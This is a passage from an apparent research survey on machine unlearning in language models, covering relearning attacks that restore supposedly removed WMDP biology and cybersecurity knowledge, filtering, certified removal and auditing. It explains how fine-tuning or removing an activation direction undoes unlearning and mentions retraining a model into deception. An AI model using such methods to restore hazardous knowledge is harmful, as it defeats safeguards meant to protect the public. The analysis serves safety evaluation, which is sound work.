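|---|---|
| Original | 72% |
| Unlearned | 62% |
| Clean control, which never saw the facts | 30% |

The plain ratio is 62/72, or 86%. But a model that knew nothing and guessed would score 25%, for a ratio of 35%. It is more informative to measure both scores from the control:

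(62 − 30) / (72 − 30) = 76%

So about three quarters of the knowledge came back. Correcting for guessing also lowers Deeb and Roger's 88%. If the original model scored between 60% and 90%, recovering 88% of that score means recovering 79% to 83% of its advantage over guessing.

With only 157 questions, luck also matters. The 95% margin of error on a score of 62% is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 157) ≈ 0.076

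or 7.6 percentage points. That alone puts the share recovered anywhere between 58% and 94%, and the other two scores have errors of their own. Deeb and Roger ran each test with two different choices of V, which reduces the margin to at most 5.5 points.

Even so, the unlearning method in the example still fails, because 62% is far above the control's 30%. The small sample is a bigger problem when a method appears to work. A model that had kept a fifth of its knowledge would score about 38%, and 157 questions are too few to reliably distinguish that from 30%.

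Gradient difference and training on wrong answers did much better on the invented birth years, with recovery rates below 35%. If the original model scored close to 100% on these facts, the control's score of 31.2% alone would give a rate of about 31%, which would mean that retraining recovered little or no hidden knowledge. RMU still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model in relatively superficial ways that are easier to reverse. Benchmarks that first teach a model invented facts, as TOFU does with its fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more reliable than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

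This result also depended on having no duplicate names in the data. In the data for an earlier draft, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods.

They also checked that their attack could find knowledge they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned the facts by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, but the facts must still have been in the frozen layers. Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy to 83%.

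### How little training it takes

Other researchers have brought knowledge back with far less than 628 facts. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked versions of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions. They trained each on ten examples from the retain set, which covers neighbouring topics such as general biology and doesn't overlap with the forget set. These are the scores on the questions, where the original model got 64.4%:

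| Treatment | Before the attack | After ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% |
| Training to refuse | 27.9% | 57.0% |

A thousand examples restored the knowledge completely in all three cases. Ten texts on neighbouring topics can't have taught the answers to 1,273 specialist questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The last row shows that unlearning was about as easy to undo as ordinary safety training, which isn't meant to remove knowledge.

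Łucki and colleagues also undid RMU without training. They compared the activations of the original and unlearned models to find the average direction in which RMU had shifted them, then removed that direction from each layer's activations as the model ran. With this change, the unlearned model scored 64.7%. An average shift is very unlikely to contain answers to so many questions, and no training took place that could have taught them, so the result supports the conclusion that the knowledge was hidden.

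In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) retrained unlearned models on public information, such as general medical articles that did not directly answer any test question. A language model rated answers to WMDP questions from 1 to 10, and the average for one model unlearned by gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2. Some of that gain may reflect fluency rather than recovered knowledge, because gradient ascent often leaves a model writing gibberish, and training on any well-written text could make it fluent again. A clean control trained on the same articles would have shown how much of the gain came from fluency.

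Their test on TOFU is more convincing. They chose one book by each fictional author, removed every question and answer that mentioned it, and trained the unlearned model on some of the rest. The model could then name some of the missing books, including "Le Petit Sultan", a title it could hardly have guessed. The attack recovered more than 70% of the missing titles after light unlearning, but fewer after more thorough unlearning.

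A smaller experiment suggests how this happens. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of first names that included the pair "Anthony Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original lists, the model added "Mark" every time after 17 steps of retraining. It added "Mark" 23% of the time if the pair had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the association between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

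The clearest comparison with a clean control comes from image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers unlearn unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a model recognises ordinary ones whether or not it trained on them. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures fell to around 50%, about the same as for a control model trained without them. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on the retain set alone. The control stayed near 50%, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% for several of the unlearning methods. Since the retain set didn't teach the control to recognise the pictures, information about them must have survived unlearning in the other models. This experiment didn't test language models, but the results above suggest that they behave the same way.

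### The form of the training text

Researchers disagree about how closely the training text must relate to the forgotten material. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), which tested variants of RMU, reports that a few related examples fully restored what its models had unlearned, while unrelated examples did not. Łucki and colleagues call their ten examples unrelated, but those texts came from a neighbouring field and so were closer to the forgotten material than a cookery article would be.

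Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of a sentence can matter more than its topic. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then retrained it on one of two sets:

- other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born;
- questions with the same wording about the names of different authors.

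Retraining on questions about other people's names consistently brought back more of the forgotten authors' names than retraining on questions about those authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, even though they contained the forgotten names, while the questions about other people's names restored them within a few steps.

Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason by measuring which words the model had become less likely to produce. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrase "The full name of the author is", which all the answers shared, and had suppressed the names much less. Once retraining restored the phrase, the model produced the name again. The researchers therefore used GPT-4o to reword the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, the same attack recovered no names, and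 the model kept more of its knowledge about other authors.

This affects companies that let customers fine-tune a model without giving them a copy of it. A company can filter customers' training data for text about a person the model was made to forget, but harmless questions about other people would pass the filter.

### Methods built to withstand retraining

Some developers try to make relearning difficult. RepNoise scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model supplied by the method's designers, trying a wide range of training speeds and lengths, and got accuracy as high as they did by training the original model. Another method, TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers. TAR's designers showed that fine-tuning only a small number of weights could defeat it, and Siddiqui and colleagues found that it added no resistance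 to relearning in their image classifiers.

Many defences appear to succeed because of the attack settings used to test them. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and searched for the most effective settings for each pair of model and attack. Most of the defences failed. The benchmark covers safety training in general, not unlearning specifically, but a relearning test that uses only one setting can also miss a more effective attack.

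Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the image classifiers that best withstood retraining were those whose weights had moved farthest from the original model's. They built methods that push the weights away, for example by adding random noise to all of them and then training on the retain set. The resulting models resisted retraining much better but had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

Distance may be a poor guide for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some models which had unlearned TOFU authors looked robust when the attacker had only retain data, but returned most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had forgotten examples. A tester who repeated Siddiqui's attack using only the retain set could therefore pass a model that an attacker with forgotten examples would break.

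Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer a different explanation for why unlearning is fragile. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in most others. Unlearning mainly changes the model along the few main directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. By their approximation, the share reversed along a direction after n training steps is

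1 − e^(−cσ²n)

where σ² is how much the activations vary in that direction and c is a constant. If retraining reverses 95% of the change along one direction, it reverses only 3% along another with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method therefore makes its changes along the minor directions. They tested it with T and V on Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which the original model answered correctly 57.6% of the time:

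| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After retraining on T |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor directions | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR, minor directions | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Two of the methods already existed: MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of certain layers, and CIR, which filters the main directions out of each training update. The last row is impressive because the model's general knowledge score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. But the new idea did little alone, and most of the resistance appeared when CIR was added. The final 31.6% is close enough to the score from guessing that the difference could be chance. V contained at most 157 questions, a fifth of the 785 that Deeb and Roger kept, so the margin of error for a single split is at least 7 points.

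The formula also implies that an attacker could reverse 95% of the change along the minor directions with a hundred times as many steps. Xiao and colleagues argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because the training signals in those directions cancel out across examples. Their argument addresses whether an attacker can undo the change, but it doesn't show that the facts have left the weights.

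In November 2026, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* reported a method that shapes a model so that further training makes slow progress. After retraining on 60 samples from WMDP's biology forget set, a Zephyr model unlearned with ordinary NPO answered 63% of the questions correctly, about the same as the original Zephyr in Łucki and colleagues' work. With the new protection it answered 36%, which is still above guessing. The method strongly resists retraining on 60 samples, but an attacker with a larger collection of biology papers would train on more.

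### When retraining teaches the answer

The T and V test supports a conclusion about hidden knowledge only if a model can't learn V from T. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this condition can fail on TOFU. They took Phi-1.5, which had never seen TOFU's fictional authors because it was released before TOFU existed, and trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about them. Its accuracy on other questions rose significantly. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have wrongly concluded that the unlearning method had only hidden the knowledge.

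Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark, but there are two simpler possible explanations. A small model may just have become better at answering multiple-choice questions. The training questions may also have helped with the test questions, since one answer about a person can help with another. The benchmark has ten questions per author, so if the researchers drew 500 of the 2,000 at random, the training questions would have covered about 94% of the authors. Researchers can address all three explanations by retraining a clean control in the same way and measuring recovery relative to its score. Deeb and Roger did this for their birth-year questions. For historical events and WMDP, they had no model that lacked only those facts, so they relied on choosing questions with little overlap.

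Behaviours and skills are harder to test this way. Knowing one programming trick helps with the next, so the ability to program doesn't divide into independent facts, and Deeb and Roger say their test doesn't cover such abilities. A similar doubt applies to *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), which trained models to stop giving deceptive answers and then tried to bring the behaviour back. After 25 examples of deception, one model was deceptive 88.3% of the time on new questions. The behaviour may still have been in the weights, but 25 examples might also be enough to teach an honest model to deceive. Telling which happened would require the same attack on a model that had never learned the behaviour.

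### When nothing comes back

That experiment also shows how much a negative result depends on when the tester stops. After ten examples, the same model had been deceptive only 2% to 3% of the time, so a tester who stopped there would have reported that the behaviour was gone.

Retraining can also fail to recover knowledge because unlearning broke the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran a relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been unlearned on WMDP. The version unlearned with RMU regained about 27 percentage points. Some others regained little, but their general behaviour had collapsed, so they could not have used the knowledge even if it was still there. Low recovery is therefore evidence of removal only if the model still works.

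The question format also affects how much knowledge retraining appears to recover. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Accuracy returned to the original level when they scored the letter (A, B, C or D) the model ranked highest, but not when they compared the probabilities of the answers written out in full, especially after NPO. Hu and colleagues likewise found it easy to restore a model's multiple-choice answers after RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences. Had either team tested only full answers or sentence completion, it would have underestimated how much knowledge remained in the model.

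A model can resist retraining even when nobody has tried to remove anything from it. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, divided one set of its weights by 24 and multiplied another by 24. The model always multiplies these two sets together, so the products and the model's answers stayed the same. But ordinary training then took 225 updates, up from 125, to reach 60% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions used for training. After 293 updates, the model scored 42.7% on questions it hadn't trained on, compared with 60.0% without the rescaling.

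A comparable model whose developers had filtered such material out of its training data scored 45.3% in the same test. The two scores are too close to rank, so this measure did not distinguish a model that had lost no knowledge from one that had never been trained on the material. An attacker who suspected the rescaling could reverse it in a single pass over those weights, without any training. The rescaling also moved the weights far from their original values, which is another reason not to treat distance as a sign of removal.

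## Leaving the information out of training, or retraining without it

A tester who has only the finished weights can't always distinguish missing knowledge from knowledge that is hard to reach, as Rosati and colleagues' rescaled model showed. The developer can offer better evidence because it knows what text it trained the model on. If nothing in that text states a fact or makes it more likely, the weights can't contain the fact, and no attack on them can beat the baseline. But it is hard to make sure that the text meets this condition.

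### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They first had another model list key terms from 24,453 documents on topics related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A looser version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a trained classifier, which let nearly half of them through. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

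The researchers tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, but always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test of 1,076 questions, which measured the probability a model gave to the full text of each answer separately, so that it couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and they showed no loss of general knowledge.

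The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the text the filter was meant to exclude. This took about 10,000 steps, or 17 hours on two graphics cards. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end.

Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave clearer evidence of whether the knowledge was hidden or absent. It quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, so circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change after the same fine-tuning.

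Attackers may still be able to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The attack used only 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the main obstacle to be the shortage of suitable text, and point out that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make. But that sum includes the cost of the test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

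### An attack that worked on only one kind of question

One attack adjusted the model's activations at five layers. The researchers tuned the adjustment until the model answered 32 sample questions correctly, then applied it to the rest of the test. It worked better than they expected on multiple-choice questions but failed when they scored the written-out answers. They suspect that the adjustment taught the model general tricks for choosing between options, which seems likely because an attack that had uncovered facts should have improved both scores.

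A failed experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers tried to make the models more resistant by having a Claude model rewrite the biology documents with false information and adding the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead. False documents can't teach true facts unless the rewriting left some in, so the models may have become familiar enough with biology to spot plausible answers. A tester could check for this effect by running the same attack on questions about invented organisms, where there is no knowledge to uncover.

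### Putting the missing text in the prompt

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given each question with its abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

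If a company says that its model's weights don't contain someone's medical history, a correct answer based on a document in the prompt doesn't refute the claim. But if the company says that the model can't help anyone find that history, giving the model a web search tool may be enough to disprove it. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can find the document could also read it without the model. That is less reassuring when the document is hard to understand and the model can explain it.

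### What a filter leaves behind

A single document can contain information about several subjects. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from the small amount quoted in some of the English pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite this as a reason to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. They replaced each medical token with a placeholder to try to stop models from learning medicine while still letting them learn biology.

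On medical text, the largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

Even a good filter can miss a lot of text. Suppose that 0.1% of a 550-billion-token training set concerns a subject, and the filter catches 99% of it. The model still trains on 5.5 million tokens about that subject, roughly the length of 40 novels. A stricter filter would miss less but also remove more harmless text. The remaining text can also imply what the filter removed. For example, a filter might delete every sentence that gives a person's age but keep one that gives their year of birth.

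*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the damage from labelling mistakes. During training, the method tries to confine what the model learns from the labelled text to certain weights, which the developer can delete afterwards. It is meant to confine what the model learns from related text that the labels missed to those weights too. In a test on a model trained on Wikipedia, it removed biology knowledge more effectively than filtering did at any given loss of other knowledge. A developer who uses this method can claim only that the material's effects were confined to the deleted weights, since the model did see the material during training.

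### Training against a subject

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from a collection of web text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here the ordinary training between these steps could repair the damage to other subjects.

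To test resistance, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. These are the numbers of tokens it took, in millions:

| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
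| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, the largest model needed 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. But 2.09 million tokens is only a few hundred research papers of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens each, and every model in the table reached the target. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small in absolute terms.

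The table also suggests that a model's ability in a subject is a poor guide to how hard it is to teach the model that subject. Rathi and Radford's measure of medical ability favoured token filtering over document filtering by a factor of more than 200, but here token filtering only about doubled the number of tokens needed to teach the largest model.

Filtering alone failed here after 0.1 million tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood 305 million, but the two studies used different models, subjects and measures of success. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at that just by learning how such papers are laid out and phrased. The unfiltered model that set the target was not fine-tuned on the same papers, and doing so would have set a fairer target.

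Glarou and Jaggi also found that a model can perform very badly on suppressed material and still be easy to retrain. Training software uses running averages of past updates to help choose the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, a small model's loss on medical papers was 10.99 higher than the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.47 higher when the averages were separate. Retraining either version took about 1.6 times as many tokens as retraining a model that had only been filtered. Almost all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of retraining.

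Filtering supports the claim that a model's weights don't depend on the contents of the removed documents. Suppression weakens that claim because the model still trains on the medical documents, if only to make them less likely. Suppression may be acceptable to a developer who wants to make dangerous knowledge hard to restore. It would be a bad way to handle a patient's request for deletion, because the company would have to keep using the patient's record.

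### Kimi K3.1 Pro's remaining hacking ability

Filtering works best for facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it has not reliably prevented general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which need no precise knowledge. Skills are also hard to filter out, because a model can build them from related skills.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can now download, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), a commentary on the announcement, explains that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security exercises among the tasks the model practised. Moonshot removed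 both and kept the general coding material.

It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). So the removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept 48 of the 57 percentage points that the version without the removal gained over K3.

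So much ability may have remained for at least two reasons. The missing material may have mattered little, because exploiting a flaw draws heavily on general programming skill and the test supplied the source code and a hint. The model may also have kept much of what it had learned from other security-related text. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) says Moonshot removed the data from "the training corpus", which could give readers the impression that the model had never seen any. Telling the two explanations apart would require a model trained from scratch without security material.

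Moonshot said that it aimed not to release open weights that would extend what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models already publicly available. It did not claim that the model couldn't hack, so a score of 81% is compatible with what it said. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model on security material again, and the 90.5% gives a rough idea of how much ability they might restore.

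### Retraining without one record

A person who asks a company to delete their data usually wants it to remove particular records, not a whole subject. The company can do this exactly by discarding the model and training a new one without them. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two runs rarely produce the same weights. Removal is therefore exact if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the records would.

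Retraining meets this standard only if the company removes every copy of the records from the training data, does not start from the old weights, and does not use training examples that the old model wrote. Even then, the guarantee covers only the records, not the facts in them, which the new model may learn from other documents.

Sharding reduces the computation needed for retraining. The company divides the data at random into, say, 20 shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by voting. To delete one record, it retrains only the model trained on that record's shard, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. Saving copies of each model during training reduces this further, because the company can restart from the last copy made before training reached the record. Researchers call the combined method SISA training.

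The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. With m shards of equal size and k records to delete, the expected share of the models that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/m)^k

With 20 shards, deleting one record means retraining 5% of them. If records are assigned to shards at random, deleting 20 records means retraining 64% of the shards on average, and deleting 60 means retraining 95%. A person mentioned in a thousand documents will probably appear in every shard. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which may be enough for a simple classifier but is a serious disadvantage for a language model.

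### Certified removal

Certified removal allows a company to adjust the existing model instead of retraining it, as long as the result is provably hard to distinguish from a retrained one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, give the definition. Let A(D) be the model that training produces from data D, let F be the records to delete, and let U be the procedure that adjusts the model. U achieves (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every set S of possible models,

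Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and

Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, the two probabilities are equal and removal is exact.

As with differential privacy, the first inequality limits every attack on the adjusted model, including relearning attacks. Suppose an attacker can guess a deleted diagnosis from 5% of the models trained without the record. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, the attacker can succeed on at most 8.2% of the adjusted models (5% × e^0.5). The second inequality rules out an adjusted model that avoids the diagnosis so consistently that an attacker can infer it from its absence.

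Such certificates are easiest to obtain for models with a convex loss, such as linear and logistic regression. The loss is then shaped like a bowl, and training finds the lowest point. Deleting a record moves that point slightly, and the company can estimate where it goes:

θ′ = θ + H⁻¹g

Here θ is the old weights and θ′ the new ones. The gradient g measures how the deleted record's loss changes with the weights, and H measures the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. For linear regression with squared errors, this step gives exactly the weights that retraining would. For logistic regression it comes close, and adding random noise can hide the remaining error.

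A neural network's loss has many low points, so the same calculation can't be used to find where retraining would have ended up. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain that a developer can still get a certificate by fine-tuning the network on the retained data with added noise. But the noise that protects the deleted record can also damage everything else the network has learned. Popular methods for language models, such as NPO and RMU, don't provide such a certificate.

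Zhang, Wang and colleagues also derive limits on how much forgotten ability can return when someone changes a model's weights by up to a given distance, and they extend these limits to models with certified removal. The limits do not cover an attacker who trains long enough to move the weights farther than that, but such an attacker may be teaching the model the material again, which no removal method can prevent.

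### Training a fresh model on an unlearned model's answers

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the output of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher is an unlearned model, the student starts from random weights and learns only from the probabilities that the teacher gives to possible next tokens. It never receives the teacher's weights, where the forgotten material may still be hidden. If Y is the forgotten answer, and the student's starting weights and the prompts don't depend on it, then

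I(student, Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs, Y)

The student can't learn more about the answer than the teacher's outputs reveal.

Lee and colleagues (2025), cited by Rathi and Radford, found that a student model distilled from an unlearned model can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues note that those experiments used models with at most 500 million parameters and 500 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, far fewer than the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance*.

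The protection depends on how rarely the teacher reveals the forgotten information. If the teacher gives the forgotten answer 1% of the time, a student that imitates it perfectly will too. The developer can reduce this risk by leaving out prompts that touch on the forgotten subject, but that again requires a filter. The student also needs full training, so distillation loses the main advantage of unlearning, which is that it avoids training a new model.

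### Comparing the models from before and after

Exact retraining guarantees that the new model alone reveals nothing about the deleted record, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who also has the old model. The two models differ because of the record, and if the model is simple, that difference can be enough to reconstruct the record completely.

Suppose a clinic publishes a formula, fitted by linear regression, that predicts a patient's blood pressure from their age. One patient asks the clinic to delete her data, and it fits the formula again without her:

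- before: 120.4 + 0.58 × (age − 50)
- after: 120 + 0.50 × (age − 50)

The attacker also knows from a published summary that the 100 remaining patients have an average age of 50, with a standard deviation of 10 years.

In a regression of this kind, the errors (actual blood pressure minus predicted) add up to zero. They also add up to zero after each is multiplied by the patient's distance in years from age 50. Both rules hold for the new formula and the 100 remaining patients. At age 50, the old formula predicts 0.4 more than the new one, so its errors for those 100 patients add up to −40. Its errors for all 101 patients must add up to zero, so the deleted patient's error must have been +40.

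The slopes differ by 0.08, and the squared distances from age 50 add up to 100 × 10², or 10,000. Multiplying these gives 800. If each remaining patient's error under the old formula is multiplied by their distance from age 50, the results therefore add up to −800, so the deleted patient must have contributed +800. Her error was 40, so she is 800 / 40 = 20 years older than 50, or 70. The old formula predicts 132 for that age, and adding her error gives her blood pressure, 172.

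The attacker has recovered her entire record, even though the clinic retrained exactly and neither formula alone reveals it. If two patients had left at the same time, the attacker would have had two equations for four unknown numbers. Deleting records in batches therefore helps, unless the attacker already knows the other records in the batch.

One record affects a large neural network in a much less orderly way, and differences in the random choices made during training partly obscure the effect. Comparing two models still helps an attacker. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment with inserted documents, access to an otherwise identical model trained without those documents raised the attack's AUC from 0.566 to 0.767, and a model trained on the data in a different order helped nearly as much.

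If a developer deletes a document, retrains and publishes the new model, anyone who kept the old model can compare the two to look for information about the deleted document. Certified removal doesn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the new model. Training the original model with differential privacy does limit the attack, since the old model then reveals little about any one record and the retrained model doesn't depend on the deleted record. Without differential privacy, the developer has to keep attackers from getting the old model, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

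## Deciding what evidence a claim of removal needs

A developer who uses unlearning, filtering or retraining to remove information from a model still has to show other people that it is gone. Researchers disagree about what evidence is enough. Some accept a good score on a public benchmark. Others also want tests that ask for the information in other ways or attack the model. The strictest accept only a mathematical guarantee or a record of training that an auditor can check.

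### Benchmarks, attacks and guarantees

A fixed benchmark takes few resources to run, and anyone can repeat the test. Because the questions are set in advance, the developer can't drop the ones its model fails, and a tester can't keep adding new ones until the model gets one right by luck. Buyers can also compare methods, since every developer faces the same questions.

That comparison can mislead them, though, as the full results of Diamant and colleagues' attacks on Llama 3 show for WMDP's biology questions:

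| Unlearning method | Benchmark score | Score under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 25% | 28% |
| SimNPO | 26% | 60% |
| OrthoGrad | 27% | 62% |
| NPO | 29% | 54% |
| ELM | 33% | 49% |

ELM scored worst of the five methods on the benchmark, but only RMU held up better under attack. A buyer relying on the benchmark would have preferred SimNPO, OrthoGrad and NPO to ELM, even though attacks recovered more information from all three.

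Lizzo and Heck want future benchmarks to test three levels, each more demanding than the last:

1. the original questions;
2. other ways of reaching the same fact, such as rewordings, translations, other scripts or images;
3. deliberate attacks, such as specially constructed prompts or further training.

This scheme is attractive because testers can match the amount of testing to the claim. A claim about ordinary customers' questions needs the first two levels, and a claim about published weights needs all three. Lizzo and Heck also want benchmarks to report which ways of asking were used to test a claim, so that readers can see which were not tried. But the list of possible attacks is endless, so a tester can never complete the third level. Lizzo and Heck accept that such testing can't certify deletion.

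The main argument for demanding a guarantee is that it also covers attacks nobody has tried. Zhang, Wang and colleagues add that testers should judge a model by how easily small changes to its weights bring the knowledge back, as well as by how it behaves on delivery. In their test on image classifiers, models from two of three unlearning methods were more vulnerable to such changes than models retrained without the data. Nobody can try every small change, but a proof can cover all of them up to a given size. Certified removal is rarely practical for large language models, though, so the realistic alternative is documentation that the developer filtered the training data or retrained without the records, which someone then has to verify.

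### Why weights can't prove that a developer unlearned

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that inspecting the finished weights can't show an auditor whether data was removed, because different data can produce the same weights.

Training adjusts the weights in steps, and each step uses the average effect of a batch of records. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and trains on three records at a time. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ measure how strongly each record pulls on the weight, the step is

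new w = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃) / 3

where η is a small constant. Pulls of 2, 4 and 9 average 5, and so do pulls of 3, 5 and 7. If Bob's record was the one with a pull of 9, the developer can say that it used the other batch, and the weight will fit that story perfectly. Larger batches make this easier because their averages vary less. Averages over 1,000 records typically vary only a tenth as much as averages over ten.

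Many researchers have counted a model as unlearned if training without the record could have produced its weights. Thudi and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to meet this definition without changing the model.

A training log doesn't solve the problem. The developer saves a copy of the weights after every step, along with the batch used, and an auditor recomputes each step from the previous copy. The auditor has to allow a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. A dishonest developer already has the genuine log and only needs to replace the batches that contain Bob's record. The saved weights stay the same, so small errors don't build up from one step to the next.

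Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images and kept the closest match, which reproduced a training step to within about 0.000001. When they could choose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images, they still got within 0.0001. They tested steps separately, on this one network, and they concede that a stricter check might catch the substitution. Language models have far more weights to match, so forging a log for one may be harder.

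Their argument is about a developer who wants to prove that it honoured a deletion request, not an attacker who wants Bob's diagnosis. If other records could easily have stood in for Bob's, the weights probably reveal little about him in particular, and Thudi and colleagues note that this gives some privacy. But those records might match his only closely, and Rosati and colleagues' model with a single weight could still reveal a label when the weight was almost zero. An attack that extracts the information from the weights therefore disproves a claim of removal, but the weights can't prove one.

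### Auditing the process

Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check how the developer produced the model. The unlearning procedure must have the property the developer relies on, and the developer must have run it. A certificate of removal covers only the procedure, not whether the developer ran it.

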